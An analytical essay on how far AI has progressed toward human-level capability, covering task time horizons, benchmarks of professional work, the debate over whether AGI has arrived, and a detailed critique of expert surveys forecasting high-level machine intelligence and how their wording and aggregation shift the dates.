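Some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this does not apply to recent growth, which has come in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

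### What the software tasks leave out

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a machine can do 27 hours of any professional's work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also compares the machine with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who has to work out what an established employee already knows.

The biggest omission from these comparisons is probably work that can't be graded automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge the whole result than when a program checks it. This may be partly because developers train models by rewarding answers that work. That is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

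METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though apparently not yet enough for METR to want to use the evaluations they design. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

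METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Professional work

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 tried to measure AI performance on paid work directly, and their first results seem to contradict each other. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare models' work with human experts' on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of cases. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

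The design of the two tests explains much of the difference. A GDPval task comes with a full brief and usually ends in a document or a set of slides. A freelance project may take a person several days, involve many kinds of file, and fail because of one bad component. Both results are over a year old and the best models have improved greatly since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ability, but they still show how much the claim that AI "can do professional work" depends on the type of work.

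A more recent test comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of general capability. Epoch is a single employer with demanding work, and a typical adult would probably fail too. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that the best models can already replace any office worker.

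OpenAI has a much larger record of real work in its own offices. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. The first two rows below show the results for two ranges of task length, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons in the last two rows are rough calculations from those results. They treat each range as a single task near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the curve from METR's method through the two points.

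| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less certain because they assume that the curve keeps its shape for tasks far shorter than any in the data. If they are even roughly right, the agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, but the length of the tasks they could do reliably barely increased. Reliability matters more to an employer who has to check everything an agent does.

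The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used the general capability scores of the models in use at OpenAI and Google to estimate their METR horizons. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times that in Google's. Naam thinks forecasters who rely on benchmarks have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice.

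Naam's critics have replied that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80%, but they explain the gap at 50% less well, because the implied horizon there of about 2¼ hours is still far below METR's 27 hours.

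The type of task may affect how hard it is for these agents more than its length does. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths of task in October. In September, an earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures are compatible with this claim if it means that the system sometimes completes such tasks.

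Cost is a further obstacle to HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or nearly $6 million over 250 working days. These are the heaviest users, and their agents may do the work of many people. But a machine can be capable of a job before it is cheap enough to count as HLMI. On a plain reading, HLMI also includes physical work, which none of these tests measures.

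### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields span philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their argument, and several philosophers replied in the comments.

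Chen and colleagues think that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but that everyone can recognise clear cases. A human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. We judge other people by how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think that fairness requires the same standard for machines. Since large language models pass the Turing test and perform as well as experts in some fields, we already have better evidence that they are intelligent than we have for most people we meet.

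They then answer a series of objections:

- **Models have no goals of their own.** Neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if we think of it as something that gave correct answers only when asked.
- **Models have no body.** People would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio.
- **Models have no model of the world.** Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different.
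- **Models make things up.** Humans also have false memories and report them confidently.
- **Models need far more data than children.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the starting point. Like critics of Legg and Hutter's measure, he objects that an enormous look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. When we see a person behave intelligently, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and he thinks using that knowledge is good reasoning, not bias. His objection is strong if AGI requires a particular kind of inner process, but it doesn't apply to a definition based on the work a machine can do, because the table would meet that definition.

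Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define AGI by what humans can do but call it "an anthropocentric bias" when critics include tasks that involve moving a body. Will Conner, who claimed no expertise, found the article's reply about goals too quick, because a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals when its situation changes. Elisa Freschi objected that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Martin Peterson, however, found the article "pretty good and convincing".

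The reply about children and data is the weakest. Much human work consists of learning things that no training data contain, such as how a particular office runs, and a model that cannot store new memories does not learn these things even slowly. The reply would be fair if a model eventually learned everything its job required.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an ordinary individual, accept "almost all" tasks, and allow strength in one area to count as evidence of general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues require the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, and so score GPT-5 at 57%. Epoch compares models with its own employees. A model could meet the first standard and fail the other two without any of the assessments being wrong.

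Chen and colleagues could reply that critics keep raising the standard. A Scientific American writer describes a friend who thinks that most people in 1995 would have considered current systems humanlike or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that once seemed unique to humans. This does happen, but it can be reasonable. People who expected any machine that could converse to be able to do a clerk's job have learned that a machine can converse without being able to do the job, so it makes sense for them to stop treating conversation as a test of it.

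The choice of standard has had commercial consequences. Under a 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so success in conversation would probably not persuade the panel.

### Whether greater capability brought generality

The first claim, that work on intelligent machines leads to AGI, looks much more plausible now than it did when the best systems played chess. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss law, and models have become broader as they have become more capable. Critics who expected each ability to need its own system were wrong.

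The evidence is weaker for the stronger reading of the claim, that work on narrow systems eventually produces a general one. Developers built these models by training large networks on very broad data, not by combining narrow programs for tasks such as chess and translation, and some of them, including OpenAI, were aiming at AGI from the start. Their success shows that researchers who try to build general systems can get a long way, but it shows much less about where the field would have gone if nobody had tried.

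The models are still uneven, and they are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. If training on these tasks also improves a model's judgement about which research question to pursue, the weaker abilities should catch up as developers continue this training. If it does not, developers will need another way to train judgement, and closing the remaining gap to the human threshold could take much longer than the doubling times suggest.

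## Surveys of AI researchers since 1972

The mid-century date comes from surveys of AI researchers about when machines would reach human level. The early surveys polled a few dozen people who were already interested in the question. Since 2016, most have polled researchers who publish at or attend leading AI conferences. The survey questions cover different events, so the dates are not directly comparable, and each survey records only what respondents believed at the time.

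### Early polls of interested people

In 1972 Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. He published the answers in *Nature* the following year. Respondents chose from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The options were too coarse to give a precise date, since someone who expected such a system in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Respondents also could not say how sure they were.

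Most of the surveys cited today are much more recent. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI about several milestones. The median date was 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. With only 21 respondents, replacing two or three of them could have moved the median by years.

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

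Neither of these conference polls can represent AI researchers in general, because someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, or centuries away, is unlikely to attend a conference about it.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to reach a wider range of people. They invited 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The later AI Impacts surveys set a much higher threshold, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

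| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The overall date of 2040 strongly reflects the answers from the AGI conferences, which made up 42% of the total. The other three groups all gave dates close to 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as "around 2040-2050", which is a fairer description than the single year people usually quote. The most-cited authors were the group most representative of the field's leading researchers, but only 29 replied.

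### Surveys of conference authors and attendees, 2016 to 2019

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the names on a year's conference papers make a reasonable list of the people active in the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading conferences. They received 352 answers, a response rate of 21%. Because they invited everyone on the list, their own opinion of who counts as an expert could not affect the result.

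The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, or 45 years after the survey. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. Because this gap is so wide, the aggregate date depends heavily on how many people from each region answer. The sample also left out AI researchers who published elsewhere, including many who worked on robotics or automated planning.

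In early 2017, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news site for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The median date for human-level machines was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. Walsh's definition of such machines was close to Müller and Bostrom's, yet the AI researchers' date was 21 years later than the one from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The field had made obvious progress between the two surveys, so the difference probably comes from who was asked.

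Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and based their forecasts on 165 responses. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of all the tasks people are paid to do by 2043, 25 years later, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do 99% by 2068, 50 years later. Attendees of the one conference about human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, which is consistent with the polls of 2009 and 2011.

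In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues again surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, 296 of whom gave forecasts. The survey asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang had also worked on the 2016 survey, and the team recontacted some of its respondents. The new respondents in 2019 held views similar to those of the 2016 group, which is some evidence that the earlier result was not due to who happened to reply.

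### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

Grace's group, AI Impacts, has since repeated the 2016 survey three times with nearly the same questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* again invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML. It ran from 12 June to 3 August and received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%.

The 2022 result appears in print with two dates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, or by 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060 for the same survey, because small code changes and better data cleaning shifted the result slightly. The 2016 result also sometimes appears as 2058, perhaps because someone fitted the answers a little differently, but AI Impacts has kept to 2061, which is 2016 plus 45 years.

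When AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result, it described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. That was the change in the wait, from 45 years to 37, and it could be mistaken for a change in the forecast date. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the date had moved only two years earlier, or one after the correction.

For 2023, the group expanded from two venues to six: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and one journal, JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how it worked:

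1. The group collected the names of people who had published at these venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%.
2. It offered payment to one random set of 1,003 people and none to another, and compared the response rates.
3. On the basis of that comparison, it offered everyone $50, which respondents could take as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.
4. It sent out the main survey on 15 October 2023 and closed it on 24 October.

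About 1,600 of the addresses did not work. Of the 18,459 people who could be reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The software assigned questions at random to keep the survey short, so 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 for full automation of labour. The aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Respondents had to answer the HLMI question assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They therefore had to leave out the chance of a major war or a ban on AI research, even if they thought one quite likely, so the headline date may be earlier than the date they expected all things considered.

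The latest survey in the series dates from December 2024, but its results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no date for HLMI. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. As in earlier years, all respondents had published at top AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series mentions "tens of thousands" of people who did not take part in 2024, so the response rate can hardly have been above 8%, about half that of 2023.

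### Where "around mid-century" comes from

The table gives the year by which each group of respondents, or their aggregate forecast, put the chance of the event at 50%. Michie did not ask for probabilities, so his row gives the median answer.

| Survey | Respondents | Number | Event | Median date | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Intelligence of an adult human | 2022 | 50 |
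| Baum and others, 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | People at a machine-intelligence conference | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, the largest from AGI conferences | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| Grace and others, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
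| Walsh, 2017 | AI researchers | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 | 44 |
| Gruetzemacher and others, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 165 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and others, 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 296 | Over 90% of economic tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 (first given as 2059) | 38 |
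| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at top venues | 1,580 | HLMI | Not in the published summary | – |

Seven of the eight surveys from 2011 to 2023 have median dates between 2040 and 2061, which is the basis for saying that experts expect human-level AI around mid-century. But five of the eight dates are 2060 or later, and in 2022 "around 2060" would have been a more accurate summary of the series. "Mid-century" best fits the 2023 result, which is also the one people quote most.

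The agreement among the eight surveys is less impressive than it would be if they were independent. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys come from one project and use the same questions. Zhang worked on two of the eight, and Bostrom worked on another two. Only Walsh and Gruetzemacher ran their surveys from outside these groups. Their forecast dates are the latest in the series, though the 2016 survey's date matches Walsh's.

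The dates also do not follow the difficulty of the events very closely. Grace's survey in 2016 and Walsh's in 2017 both produced a date of 2061, although Grace asked when machines would beat human workers at every task and Walsh asked only when they would match a typical human in most professions. Many respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of human-level AI and paying less attention to the definition they were given. Differences between the two samples could also have offset the difference in wording.

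The series also looks more consistent because people usually leave out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), which in 2023 gave a date of 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining these with the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which produces a later date than 2047. The 2023 figure is also three years old now. A recent panel is a better guide to what experts believe today, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which collected expert forecasts in spring 2026.

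### Whom the largest survey represents

The 2023 survey is the largest of the eleven and has the best-documented sample. It is good evidence of what people who publish at the main AI venues think. Most respondents were fairly new to their area of AI, with a median of five years in it. The survey provides little evidence of what AI company employees who do not publish think, or people who study how businesses adopt new technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

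The larger doubt is about the 85% of people invited who did not answer. Suppose, for illustration, that they would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 on average, compared with 50% among those who answered. The figure for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%, and the median date would be some years later than 2047. If they expected faster progress than those who answered, the median date would be earlier than 2047.

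*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in one such survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

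AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that such cases had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people did not know that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which puts a rough limit on the share who came from the AI safety community.

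Most of this defence concerns the survey's results on extinction risk, which critics have focused on. It gives less reason to trust the forecast dates. Researchers who expect the future of AI to be eventful might be more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it, even if they have never thought about extinction.

The group also compared the people who answered with those who did not, using details it could look up. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and only this difference is known to be connected to forecast dates. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a balanced sample would have given a date slightly earlier than 2047. In 2016, the gap between respondents from Asia and North America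 was much larger, at 44 years.

### The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This shortened the expected wait from about 38 years to 24.

Events between the surveys are the obvious explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots, and two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of AI. Most respondents in 2023 also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first.

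The surveys did not follow the same people, so a different mix of respondents could in principle have produced the fall. AI Impacts added four venues, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this had no notable effect on opinion. A change in the regional mix could not explain much either. If the share of respondents from Asia had risen by 20 percentage points, and their forecasts were 11 years earlier than everyone else's, the overall date would have moved only about two years earlier.

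The fall also does not depend on how the survey phrased its questions. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities, and asking for probabilities reliably produces later dates. Even the respondents asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, a shorter wait than the two groups combined gave in 2022.

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts tested this change among the respondents who were asked to give years and found that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times if opinion had not changed.

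The two surveys had 32 specific tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and eleven of them moved later. This seems at odds with the forecast for when machines could do every task, which moved 13 years earlier.

The contradiction mostly disappears if the changes are measured as shares of the wait. The wait for HLMI fell by about 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell by about 35%, from 142 years to 93. Most of the specific tasks were less than ten years away. If a task was eight years away in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, it would be six years away in 2023, a quarter less. Respondents seem to have shortened most of their waits by roughly a quarter to a third, which takes more years off a long wait than a short one.

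The fall also looks less dramatic as a change in probability. In 2022 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047, the year by which the 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance. Researchers had therefore raised the chance of HLMI by 2047 by about 17 percentage points, or somewhat less if the 2022 curve was steeper in its early years. That is a substantial change, but saying only that experts "brought AGI forward by 13 years" might suggest that they had replaced one firm date with another. The year with a 10% chance moved just two years, from 2029 to 2027.

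The 2023 respondents agreed with one another no more closely than the 2022 respondents did. The larger sample made the average more precise, but individual forecasts still varied very widely. Many respondents may not have known how much they disagreed. When asked how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot".

If excitement about ChatGPT caused the fall, one might expect the dates to move later again once it wore off. The 2024 survey hints that they did, at least for mathematics. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054. The two figures may have been calculated differently,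 so the four-year difference could mean little, but researchers were no longer moving this date earlier.

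## How a survey's median date is produced and how far wording moves it

The 2047 date is calculated from the survey responses and need not be close to what any respondent expects. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to several versions of its questions, and the results show that a change of wording can move the date by decades.

### From three answers to one curve

Every respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the people asked about HLMI said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it, which the survey team calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains how the team turned these answers into a date:

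1. It discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, since the chance that something has happened by a given year cannot go down. Across all the questions about dates, this removed 555 answers from about 200 people. It recorded "never" as 100 million years.
2. It fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs.
3. For each year, it averaged the probabilities on all the fitted curves.
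4. It took the year in which this average reached 50%.

A gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Its formula is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the three questions. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those points, so it fits these answers well.

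A curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three answers, so it fits some respondents poorly. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. The team's fitting method often matched two of a person's answers exactly and ignored the third.

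Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the aggregate forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst ones failed to fit the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. So the mid-century date does not result from the choice of curve.

### What averaging does to a divided group

Averaging the years people give does not work because some answer "never". Among the roughly 875 respondents who gave years, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, and four answers of "never" would be enough to produce that figure. The team averages probabilities instead, because they cannot exceed 100%.

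Averaging respondents' probabilities can hide disagreement. Suppose only four people took the survey in 2023. Two gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an 80% chance by 2050, and two gave it a 20% chance. The average is (80 + 80 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 50%, so the group's median date is 2050, although none of the four gave HLMI a 50% chance by that year.

None of the four people has a median date near 2050. If their curves have the simplest gamma shape (k = 1), the formula becomes F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). The optimists' curve reaches 80% after 27 years if θ is 16.8 years, which gives them a median date of about 2035. For the pessimists, θ is 121 years and the median date is about 2107. Four people who all gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 would have produced the same group date, so the date alone does not show whether a group's members agree.

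Another option is to take the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean. The table shows how adding a fifth person to the group changes the result under each method.

| Group | Date from the mean | Date from the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two optimists, two pessimists | 2050 | 2050 |
| Three optimists, two pessimists | 2045 | 2035 |
| Two optimists, three pessimists | 2058 | 2107 |

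Unlike the mean, the median is a date that somebody holds, but one extra person can move it by decades when a group is evenly split. With hundreds of respondents, one person matters much less, but the mean and median can still be quite different if opinion is divided.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, even though that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply this method directly to the survey, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they would determine the result on their own.

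### How far the respondents agree

The table shows the 2023 answers about HLMI before any curve-fitting. Fifteen per cent of answers were at or below the figure in the first column, and fifteen per cent were at or above the figure in the last.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
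| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Even without the earliest and latest 15%, respondents' individual median dates ranged from 2030 to 2073, so there was no consensus on mid-century. But about 85% of those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI by 2063 at 10% or more. Most of them therefore considered it a serious possibility within a working lifetime, though they disagreed about whether it was likely.

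The FAOL answers fall into two camps, like those in the four-person example, but the HLMI answers do not. Adamczewski plotted the chance that each respondent's curve gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Almost nobody's answer is close to the average.

The narrow band around the aggregate forecast in the published charts can mislead readers because it is a 95% confidence interval for the average, not the spread of individual forecasts. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

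### Tasks against occupations

The largest wording effect comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI, which was defined by tasks, and in 2116 for FAOL, which was defined by occupations. Because the team assigned the questions at random, the two groups of respondents should have held similar opinions on average, so nearly all of the 69-year gap must come from the questions. Earlier surveys also found a large gap, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

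The two forecasts are inconsistent, although no respondent contradicted themselves, because each answered only one of the two questions. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Instead, the forecast chance was 50% for HLMI by 2047 and only 20% for FAOL by 2051.

According to the paper on the survey, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this cannot explain much of the gap. For it alone to lower the chance of FAOL by 2051 from 50% to 20%, respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 60% likely by then, even if such a disruption made FAOL impossible (50% × 40% = 20%).

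A better explanation may be what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, they gave dates for the automation of four specific jobs, then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents may have been thinking of work like their own. Someone who has just picked out the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question gave a date for "every task" without first being asked to think of a difficult one.

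AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which covers the first survey, reports that asking about specific jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts. Among people who gave probabilities, those asked about jobs first put the chance of full automation within twenty years at 0.01%, compared with 10% for those asked directly about HLMI.

If this explanation is right, there is some reason to trust the later date, because HLMI also requires machines to do the hardest tasks, and people who have considered a few of them have taken the question more literally. But one vivid example can make people too pessimistic. The team could learn more by asking some respondents the job questions before the HLMI question. If their HLMI dates then moved towards 2116, the order of the questions would explain much of the gap.

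Respondents may also have misread the FAOL question as one about when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by specialists, makes this mistake when it says that the FAOL estimate requires "economic deployment".

Even slow adoption would not obviously take seventy years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* allows for delays from high initial costs and legal limits but still expects FAOL only slightly after HLMI, arguing that a firm that kept its human chief executive could lose its market to a competitor that had automated the role.

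### Asking for years against asking for probabilities

The second experiment changes only the form of the answer. In 2023, the aggregate forecast from respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040. For those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the same chance came within 34 years, or by 2057. The headline date of 2047 blends the two forecasts in nearly equal parts. If the team had asked everyone for years, the headline date would have been 2040.

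The same thing happens with single occupations. For retail salespeople, about 85% of the people who gave years thought automation would have at least an even chance by 2043. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was exactly 50%, so a much larger share thought automation by then was less likely than not.

Nobody has established why this happens. A person who sees 40 years offered as an option may infer that HLMI could reasonably take that long, while a person who faces an empty box may start from a small round number like 10 or 20. Most of the other questions offered 50 years instead of 40. The discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable. A survey that offered some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100 would show how much the options affect the answers.

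Together, the two experiments give four versions of what is supposed to be roughly the same question. The table shows the median raw answer to each version, so curve-fitting and averaging don't affect the figures.

| Wording | Median answer in 2023 | Implied median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, asked for years | 50% chance in 20 years | 2043 |
| HLMI, asked for probabilities | 50% chance within 40 years | 2063 |
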